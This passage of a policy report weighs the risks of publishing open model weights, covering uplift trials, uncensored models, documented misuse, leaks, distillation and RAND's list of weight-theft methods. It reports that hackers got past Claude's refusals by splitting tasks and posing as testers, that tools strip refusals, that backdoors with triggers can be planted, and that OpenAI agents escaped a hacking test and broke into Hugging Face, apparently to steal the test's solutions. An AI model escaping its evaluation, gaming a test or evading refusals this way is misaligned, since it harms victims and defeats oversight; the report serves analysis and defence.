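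How much a lag matters also depends on what the leading closed models can do. If none of them gives meaningful help with a biological weapon, an open model four months behind will not either. Once a closed model does give such help, four months may be too short for defenders to respond. An average lag can't be used to predict when models will reach that point.

### A laboratory trial with novices

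Benchmarks measure what a model knows or does by itself, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 novices to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

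Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This is surprising because models outperform PhD-level experts on benchmarks of laboratory troubleshooting, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, and some steps depend on manual skill.

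But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of language models, calculated from these numbers, runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. If the models had doubled it, a trial of this size would have detected the difference well under half the time.

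Hong and colleagues' later analysis pooled the individual tasks, which many more participants completed. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than doubled chance of success. The trial therefore gives no reason to be confident that the models didn't help.

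The trial is also out of date as evidence about current models. On Epoch's index, o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4. Even the open Kimi K2.6 has a higher estimated score than GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models might be better at noticing what a beginner has misunderstood, and people may have become better at using them. A higher general score does not prove that a model would help more in a laboratory, but the trial cannot rule that out, because its null result came from weaker models.

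Developers have become less willing to rule out that their models could help develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop them. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

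Even a larger trial would not directly measure the effect of publishing weights unless it compared an open model without its refusals against the same model behind a filtered service. Recruiting for and running that trial would take time, and because open models lag closed ones by about four months, an equivalent open model might appear before the results did.

### Whether open developers run such tests

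OpenAI's test seems to be an exception, judging by Casper and colleagues' review of open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues note that other recent releases, including versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, came with refusal rates for unsafe requests. These rates are weak evidence of a model's underlying abilities.

There is also no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They recommend setting lower thresholds for concern than for closed models, because the developer cannot add protection after release. Z.AI's part in writing this guidance is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the company has tested its own models.

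Government institutes do some of the missing testing, but AISI tested GLM-5.2 after its release and planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Results from such tests can be used to warn defenders, but they come too late to influence the decision to publish.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the simplest version of this test. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but most of the gains in its biology test came from removing refusals, which is cheap, and adding a web browser. A developer that cannot afford the full exercise could still make those two changes, repeat its tests of dangerous knowledge, and compare the results with those of existing open models. This would miss what specialised training can add, but the system tested would be much closer to what an attacker will have.

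## Observed use of public models for attack and defence

Records of what people actually do with public models are patchier than tests of what they could do. The records show that open models are very widely used, that some people commit crimes with them, and that at least one company has used one to investigate an attack on itself. They also show serious misuse of closed models. Most of this evidence comes from places where someone happened to be watching, so it is a poor basis for comparing open and closed models.

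### Downloads and traffic

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. By its own count, Hugging Face (2026) had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in March. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models made up nearly half of these downloads. Elsewhere, Lambert and Brand give a total of over 3 billion, possibly because they had not yet removed abnormal spikes from the data.

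Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model file. An automated test that fetches a small model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. About three-quarters of the downloads were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the large open models that cause the most concern.

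Download totals also depend on which models they include. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 alone, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. That is more than twice what Lambert and Brand found for Qwen over their whole period. Rapid growth and a broader selection of models probably explain the difference. Alibaba claims over 3 billion downloads, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the past six months but CCPIT describes as a cumulative total across all platforms.

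Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, is a better measure of use. *State of AI* (2026) found that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates that open models account for about 15% of spending on OpenRouter and roughly three times that share of tokens, which would be about 45%. In July 2026 Mozilla put open models at about a third of real-world AI usage but only 4% of revenue.

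OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google don't appear in its data. The data also covers only models run as online services, whose providers could in principle watch for misuse. It excludes models that people run at home, which is the kind of use that withholding the weights would prevent.

Scientists would also lose access to models they use if developers withheld more of them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open models made up 59.3% of the model families in papers that used several, and that 22% of papers that used only one family used Qwen. Some security research, including Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests, also requires the weights.

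### Models with their safeguards removed

Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and many people publish the resulting models. Two research teams have tried to count these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with about 1,200 known examples and used the models and datasets they were made from to find more. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched mainly by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort the results.

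| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | Models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed |
| Models found | 11,598 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Programs on GitHub that use them | 229 | 1,643 |
| Check on the classification | The team tested 84 models, and all were uncensored | No human check |

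The two totals are similar partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads that never had built-in moderation. Many people presumably downloaded it as a starting point for their own training, so its popularity is weak evidence of demand for harmful answers.

10a Labs' data show how easy it has become to produce uncensored models. In late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the following months.

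Other people then compress these models so that they run on ordinary computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Deleting an original therefore doesn't remove the model, although action against a few large accounts would affect many copies. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere, but does not say how many.

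10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend uncensored models. GPT-5 classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This broad category covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as other content that exploits the lack of refusals. Only nine of the 1,643 programs were dedicated malware generators. The programs had an average of about seven "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like, so many of them may have had few users.

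The number of new programs began growing quickly in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, software that lets people install a model with one command. Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of uncensored models available. If so, removing such models from popular sites could discourage casual users.

Lin and colleagues looked more directly for criminal use. They found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, with offerings including erotic role-play, hacking help and malicious code. Some of the role-play involved children. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching others to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid services for criminals. The listings are few, but they show that some criminals want these models and know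 how to use them.

### Documented misuse of open models

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image models. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, studied one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The IWF judged 2,978 of them illegal under UK law. It reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody would detect them. Some offenders had fine-tuned models on pictures of particular victims.

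The IWF also found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. This count includes videos from any kind of model, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to open ones. But the offenders on the forum relied on fine-tuning and private use, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open image models add considerable risk.

Mistakes in a model are hard to correct after release. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if they lacked safety measures. This could stop new downloads, but people could still use existing copies.

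There is less public evidence of governments using open language models for attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which used an open Qwen model to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The malware accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running the model themselves. Investigators who captured the malware could see which model it used.

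### Espionage through a closed model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its closed model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The hackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

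Withholding Claude's weights did not prevent these attacks, but it helped Anthropic discover and stop them. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations, informed the authorities and later improved its tools for detecting similar behaviour. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the model's developer could have done none of this, and the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

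Anthropic still acted too late to protect the organisations the hackers had already entered. A banned group can also open new accounts or switch to an open model, and Anthropic might not know. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily verify its claims.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

The same difficulty in telling attackers from defenders caused problems for Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. The agents were running on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

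Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms that the company used an open model in its investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their online services, but the services' safeguards blocked the real attack commands and malicious code it needed to submit. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

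Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed timeline. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs on an outside system that the agents had taken over. The agents had encrypted much of their code, and GLM-5.2 helped investigators decipher most of it. The company could then establish which secrets the agents had reached and that they had accessed no customer content except five datasets.

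Some news reports credit GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite says the company used the model to contain the attack quickly. Hugging Face's written accounts credit GLM-5.2 only with analysis. The company first detected the intrusion with a separate monitoring system, which also used language models that the company does not name.

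GLM-5.2, an open model, helped Hugging Face with work that the closed services had refused, and the company didn't have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside provider. Hugging Face didn't need the most capable model, since GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months in AISI's hacking tests.

Refusals are the easier problem for closed providers to solve. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US*, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the attack to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more help with security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis. But smaller organisations may not be approved in time, and approved defenders still have to send data to the provider.

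Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue drew the stronger conclusion that defenders everywhere need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. His company's business depends on open models, which attackers can also download. In its official disclosure, the company was more cautious. It advised defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves, but added that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

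The incident also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not prevent harm if the developer loses control of the model during testing. The developer's own systems carried out the attack, and one of the models was not yet available to customers.

### What users of downloaded models take on

A company that runs an open model has to provide protections that the provider of a closed model would often supply. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an October 2026 paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA give advice on these protections. They warn that safeguards run by a model's provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. A business may need its own filters, access limits, monitoring and human review, and it has to watch for newly discovered weaknesses.

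Someone may have altered the model file before the business receives it. An attacker can add a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase that only the attacker knows. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the testers wouldn't know the trigger.

The security company ProjectDiscovery altered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When run in a coding tool, the altered model handed over a project's credentials after encountering a trigger. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. They targeted a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. Both were controlled demonstrations, so they don't show how common such tampering is.

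Attackers can also use model files to attack a computer directly. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden commands as soon as someone opens the file. Attackers have used this to spread malware, and security researchers at F5 Labs warn that scans by hosting sites do not guarantee that a file is safe.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking where a model file came from before testing how it behaves. The developer can attach a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Many people rely on repackaged models, but a company that downloads one from a stranger's account often can't make this check. Even a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the developer published. It does not reveal a backdoor that entered during the original training, and most developers of open models don't disclose their training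 data.

Closed models have weaknesses too, and their customers have to trust a provider whose systems they can't inspect. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Anthropic's Guillaume Princen says open models carry "more risk by definition", while Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replies that people can fix flaws they can see. Gilbert's point is strongest for organisations whose staff can find flaws and update their copies. Princen's employer sells closed models, and his claim is too broad to cover a company like Hugging Face, which avoided one risk by keeping its data on its own computers.

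### Why counts of misuse are hard to compare

The provider of a closed model can examine its customers' requests and count the abuse it finds, but nobody can do this for every copy of a downloaded model. Misuse of an open model is usually discovered only when offenders post the results, investigators capture malware, or police examine a suspect's computer.

If 100 criminal groups used a closed model and another 100 used open ones, the closed provider might detect 30 groups while investigators traced only five of the others to open models. Public reports would then show six times as many groups misusing the closed model, even though the real numbers were equal. The closed model would look safer if its provider monitored poorly or kept its findings private.

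Counts of uncensored models run into the thousands, but they can overstate criminal use because they include any model available to criminals, whether or not criminals have used it. Some people use these models for fiction or legitimate security testing, and some of the models may have no regular users.

The absence of reported cases is weak evidence, because an attacker who used an open model privately to find a flaw might leave no sign of it. The attack could look the same as one written by a person. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement about attacks on software rested partly on such an absence.

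Investigators could learn more by recording which models they find on seized computers, even in cases not mainly about AI. They would still miss criminals who are never caught, but they could compare the use of open and closed models without relying on providers' reports.

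## Case reports: models that were withheld, copied or leaked

Counts of misuse are weak evidence of what withholding achieves, so this section follows individual models that developers tried to withhold. Outsiders copied or imitated several of them, in two cases within two weeks. It is usually clear how quickly a restriction failed, but not how much harm followed.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The company planned to study each version before releasing the next.

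| 2019 | What became public |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI's version with 355 million |
| August | OpenAI's version with 774 million, and a Brown University copy of the full-size model |
| November | OpenAI's full version, with about 1.5 billion |

Two master's students who had never worked on language models made the Brown copy. They started from the published code for Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and changed it to match GPT-2's training method. OpenAI had described GPT-2's training data as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so the students collected similar pages. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

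The copy was not identical to GPT-2, but it predicted the next word about as well on most test texts. The students couldn't check whether they had filtered their data the same way because OpenAI had not published its filtering details. MITRE dates the replication to 22 August, so the restriction on the full model had held for about six months. MITRE lists the episode in ATLAS as case study CS0007 and concludes that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have done the same before defenders were ready.

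OpenAI had withheld the checkpoint but published a description of its method. The students relied heavily on that description and on other published material, including a text-encoding tool released with the smaller versions and the Grover code. An attacker without this material would probably have needed more time and skill.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, was also copying GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he had already published a model slightly larger than any version OpenAI had released by then, and that he would publish a full-size one on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. Researchers talked him out of it. The Brown team published theirs anyway, partly because they thought it would help people detect machine-written text. Persuasion can therefore delay publication, but only if it works on everyone who can make a copy.

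OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns and by consulting security experts. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. Solaiman and colleagues attribute most of this discussion to press coverage. It had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This method could not detect careful criminals or state agencies, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI was also reviewing its own decision.

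OpenAI used the delay to give four research organisations access to the larger versions, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and to develop a detector that identified text generated by the full model with about 95% accuracy. This defensive work is an example of the lasting gain, A, in the model of delay described earlier.

The gain was modest, because 95% accuracy is not enough when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of post. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so only 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. Attackers can also fine-tune the model to make detection harder. In one of OpenAI's tests of a simpler detector, accuracy dropped to 76% on text from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

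The last three months of withholding GPT-2 probably achieved the least. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news articles from each version of the model and asked people to judge them. People found articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, and articles from both larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. In a later experiment without hand-picked articles, the full version did somewhat better than the next largest, but the gain was smaller than from the previous step up in size. Anyone who wanted to write fake news therefore already had most of what they needed by August.

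The students' replication also produced a dataset that people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Leaked weights

Leaking a model is faster than replicating it, and the copy is usually exact. In 2022, Stability AI planned a short staged release of its image model Stable Diffusion, first as a hosted service and then as published weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began. The leak left the company less time to add safety measures. People later used models of this kind to make abuse images, but the leak probably explains little of that harm because the company had always intended to publish the weights.

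Meta's LLaMA is a better test, because the company meant to restrict access for longer. It announced the language model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. To prevent misuse, Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. One week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

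Meta had some copies and links removed by sending takedown notices to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. But the file was also spreading through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company could delete every copy.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, mostly as possible harms rather than incidents that anyone had traced to the leaked files. The next month, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Later misuse of LLaMA is therefore hard to separate from misuse of Llama 2, which was a better model.

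The third leak involved the French company Mistral, which published some of its models and sold access to others. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it resembled Mistral's commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. He did not say when the customer had received it, so it is unknown how long the model was restricted before it leaked. There is no well-known case of harm from this leak. Mistral had newer models by then, so the main damage may have been to its sales.

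Both LLaMA and the Mistral model escaped after their developers had given copies to outsiders. Suppose that n people hold a copy and each has the same small chance, q, of leaking it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 10 recipients, 22% for 50 and 92% for 500. Some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and a watermark that identifies each copy may make people more careful. But one leak is enough to make the weights public, so giving them to hundreds of approved researchers is close to publishing them. Structured access avoids this problem because users never receive the weights.

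### How distillation works

Structured access and ordinary paid services still give out the model's answers, which another developer can collect and use for training. A typical campaign has five steps:

1. Open many accounts, or buy access through a reseller.
2. Send large numbers of prompts about a valuable skill, such as writing software.
3. Save the answers and discard the poor ones.
4. Train another model to give similar answers.
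5. Use the stronger model to set further tasks or to grade the new model's attempts at them.

In the fourth step, the developer has a set of prompts, x, and the stronger model's answers, y. Training adjusts the new model's weights, θ, to make those answers more likely:

**maximise the sum of log p(y | x, θ)**

The fifth step is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training rewards the attempts that succeed. According to CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, this works well in combination with training on good answers, because a model that has learned from good answers can solve more problems during reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from. Someone who copies good answers can skip much of the slow early progress.

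Unlike the extraction attacks on small models, distillation does not recover the weights, so the copier needs a base model of its own and the computing power to train it. For a small model this can be very cheap. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. Companies also commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

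| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Anthropic's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Account data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
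| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Account data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic had withheld Claude's weights and did not sell access in China, for what it calls national security reasons. The developers allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The overall figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill.

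The restriction did little to delay MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic summarized its grounds but didn't publish the account records, so outsiders can't check which companies were responsible. Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusations, since it competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Some support comes from OpenAI, also a competitor, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain answers from American models.

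Anthropic warned that distilled models would probably lack its safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread dangerous abilities further. It did not describe any attack carried out with such a model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The accusations became a diplomatic dispute after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) calls Fable 5 Anthropic's most powerful model. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal system for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models.

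*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with other firms, denied rumours on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. He credited its progress to a new architecture and more efficient training. Moonshot also denied the later American accusations, according to a CNN report relayed in Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. Both sides could be partly right, since a model can owe most of its progress to its architecture and still have learned certain skills from Claude's answers.

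The public evidence is suggestive but weak:

- **K3 sometimes calls itself Claude.** Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers, as The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude. But such text is also common on the web, and the name does not show which version of Claude it came from.
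- **American officials say they have found traces of American models.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "watermarks" in many Chinese models, according to TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model*. Researchers can't assess this without knowing what the watermarks are and how often they appear by chance.
- **The timing was tight.** Some experts quoted by Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time separated the two releases. Anthropic had published its safety report on Fable on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared. That seems too short to shape the long first stage of training, though it might be enough to influence the last stages. Moonshot could also have used earlier versions of Claude.

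In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said the accusers had offered no proof, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised Moonshot for publishing the weights but accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view on distillation is somewhat more credible because it runs against his employer's interest.

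In September, Anthropic made a more specific accusation against Moonshot. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fake accounts to pass nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's own users to Claude. Moonshot allegedly gave those users Claude's answers under Kimi's name and kept the answers as training data. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that American claims of large-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. Independent researchers have also published findings that, according to The Stack, suggest Moonshot and Z.AI may have used the hidden reasoning of American models.

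Moonshot probably learned something from Claude, but the evidence does not show how much. K3's weaker results in hacking are consistent with a partial copy, since Claude's refusals might explain them. Refusals and filters may therefore protect the abilities that worry a developer most from being copied, even when competitors copy other abilities.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026, developers restricted particular abilities of their most capable models as well as the weights. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it was skilled at hacking. The defenders could use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model, but did not receive the weights.

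This head start was short if other closed models are counted, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also considered a major advance in hacking, appeared the same month. But no open model matched those abilities for at least three months, since Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in the July tests. The number of flaws defenders fixed in that time matters more than the length of the delay, but it is harder to count.

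OpenAI gave different users access to different functions of GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level of hacking ability, above High. It began a wider release on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI plans to widen this access through a programme for defenders.

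Astra has been out for only about a month, which is too short to judge the arrangement. The arrangement's success will depend on how well OpenAI checks its testers and how well the public version resists jailbreaks.

### Comparing the routes

| Route and case | Cost to the copier | Delay | What the copier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of GPT-2 | About $50,000 of computing, and some skill | Six months | A similar model, with its weights |
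| Leak of Stable Diffusion | Almost nothing | 12 days | The exact weights |
| Leak of LLaMA | Almost nothing | One week | The exact weights |
| Leak of the Mistral model | Almost nothing | Unknown | A compressed copy of an older model |
| Alleged distillation of Claude | Thousands of accounts, millions of exchanges, and the computing to train a model | Can start on the day of release | Some of the abilities, in a different model |

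For a developer worried about attacks on its own product, leaks are the most damaging because they give attackers the exact model, while a replica or a distilled model can serve only as a proxy. An exact copy matters less for misuse, since a model that learned hacking from Claude's answers would be as useful to a criminal as a stolen model of the same ability.

Anthropic has not said how much the alleged distillation cost. If each exchange cost five cents, the 16 million exchanges would have totaled $800,000. That is too much for most criminals but little for a company already training large models. If such a company then publishes its weights, criminals can use the resulting model without paying for the distillation.

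The routes also call for different precautions. A developer can make replication harder by keeping its methods secret, which comes under MITRE's advice on publishing information (AML.M0000). Replication becomes more expensive as models grow, and few students could repeat the training of a current leading model. Withholding the weights does not prevent distillation, but the requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can try to detect and block them. It can do almost nothing after a leak, so the main precaution is to give copies to very few people, along with protection against intruders and dishonest employees.

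### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened in these cases under the opposite decision. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, which could mean that the staged release worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that the misuse was hidden. The Brown students' copy offers a partial check, since it was public for more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI saw no significant misuse in that period either, which suggests that the full model was less dangerous than the company had feared. But far fewer people may have known about the students' copy.

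The published cases are also a biased sample. Leaks on public forums make the news, but the record leaves out model files that stayed safe for years and thefts that the thief kept quiet. The failures above therefore can't be used to calculate how often withholding fails.

Developers tend to withhold the models that worry them most, so comparing many withheld models with many published ones would not fully solve the problem. If the withheld models were later involved in more attacks, the reason might only be that they were more capable. A fairer comparison would need two models of similar ability, released at about the same time, one as a download and the other as a service. Even then, criminals who couldn't use the service might switch to the download, which would make the service look safer than it would have been if the download had not existed.

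## Expert threat assessments: protecting withheld weights from theft

Withholding a model benefits its developer only while nobody else has the weights. In the earlier model of delay, p was the chance that attackers do not get them, and a low p made withholding a net loss. Past thefts are a poor guide to p because thieves rarely announce them and owners may not notice or disclose them. The best available evidence is the judgement of people who attack and defend computer systems for a living.

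### How RAND assessed the threat

The main collection of expert threat assessments is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and listed the methods an attacker could use to reach a model's weights. Most of these methods had already worked in real attacks on other digital systems. RAND included a few others because experts thought they were likely to emerge or knew of cases that were not public.

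The list has 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
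| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Planting malicious code in machine learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

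RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for five kinds of attacker, based on how likely a single operation is to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Some methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

These scores summarise expert discussions, not measurements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score for bribery would not mean that one bribed employee could steal them.

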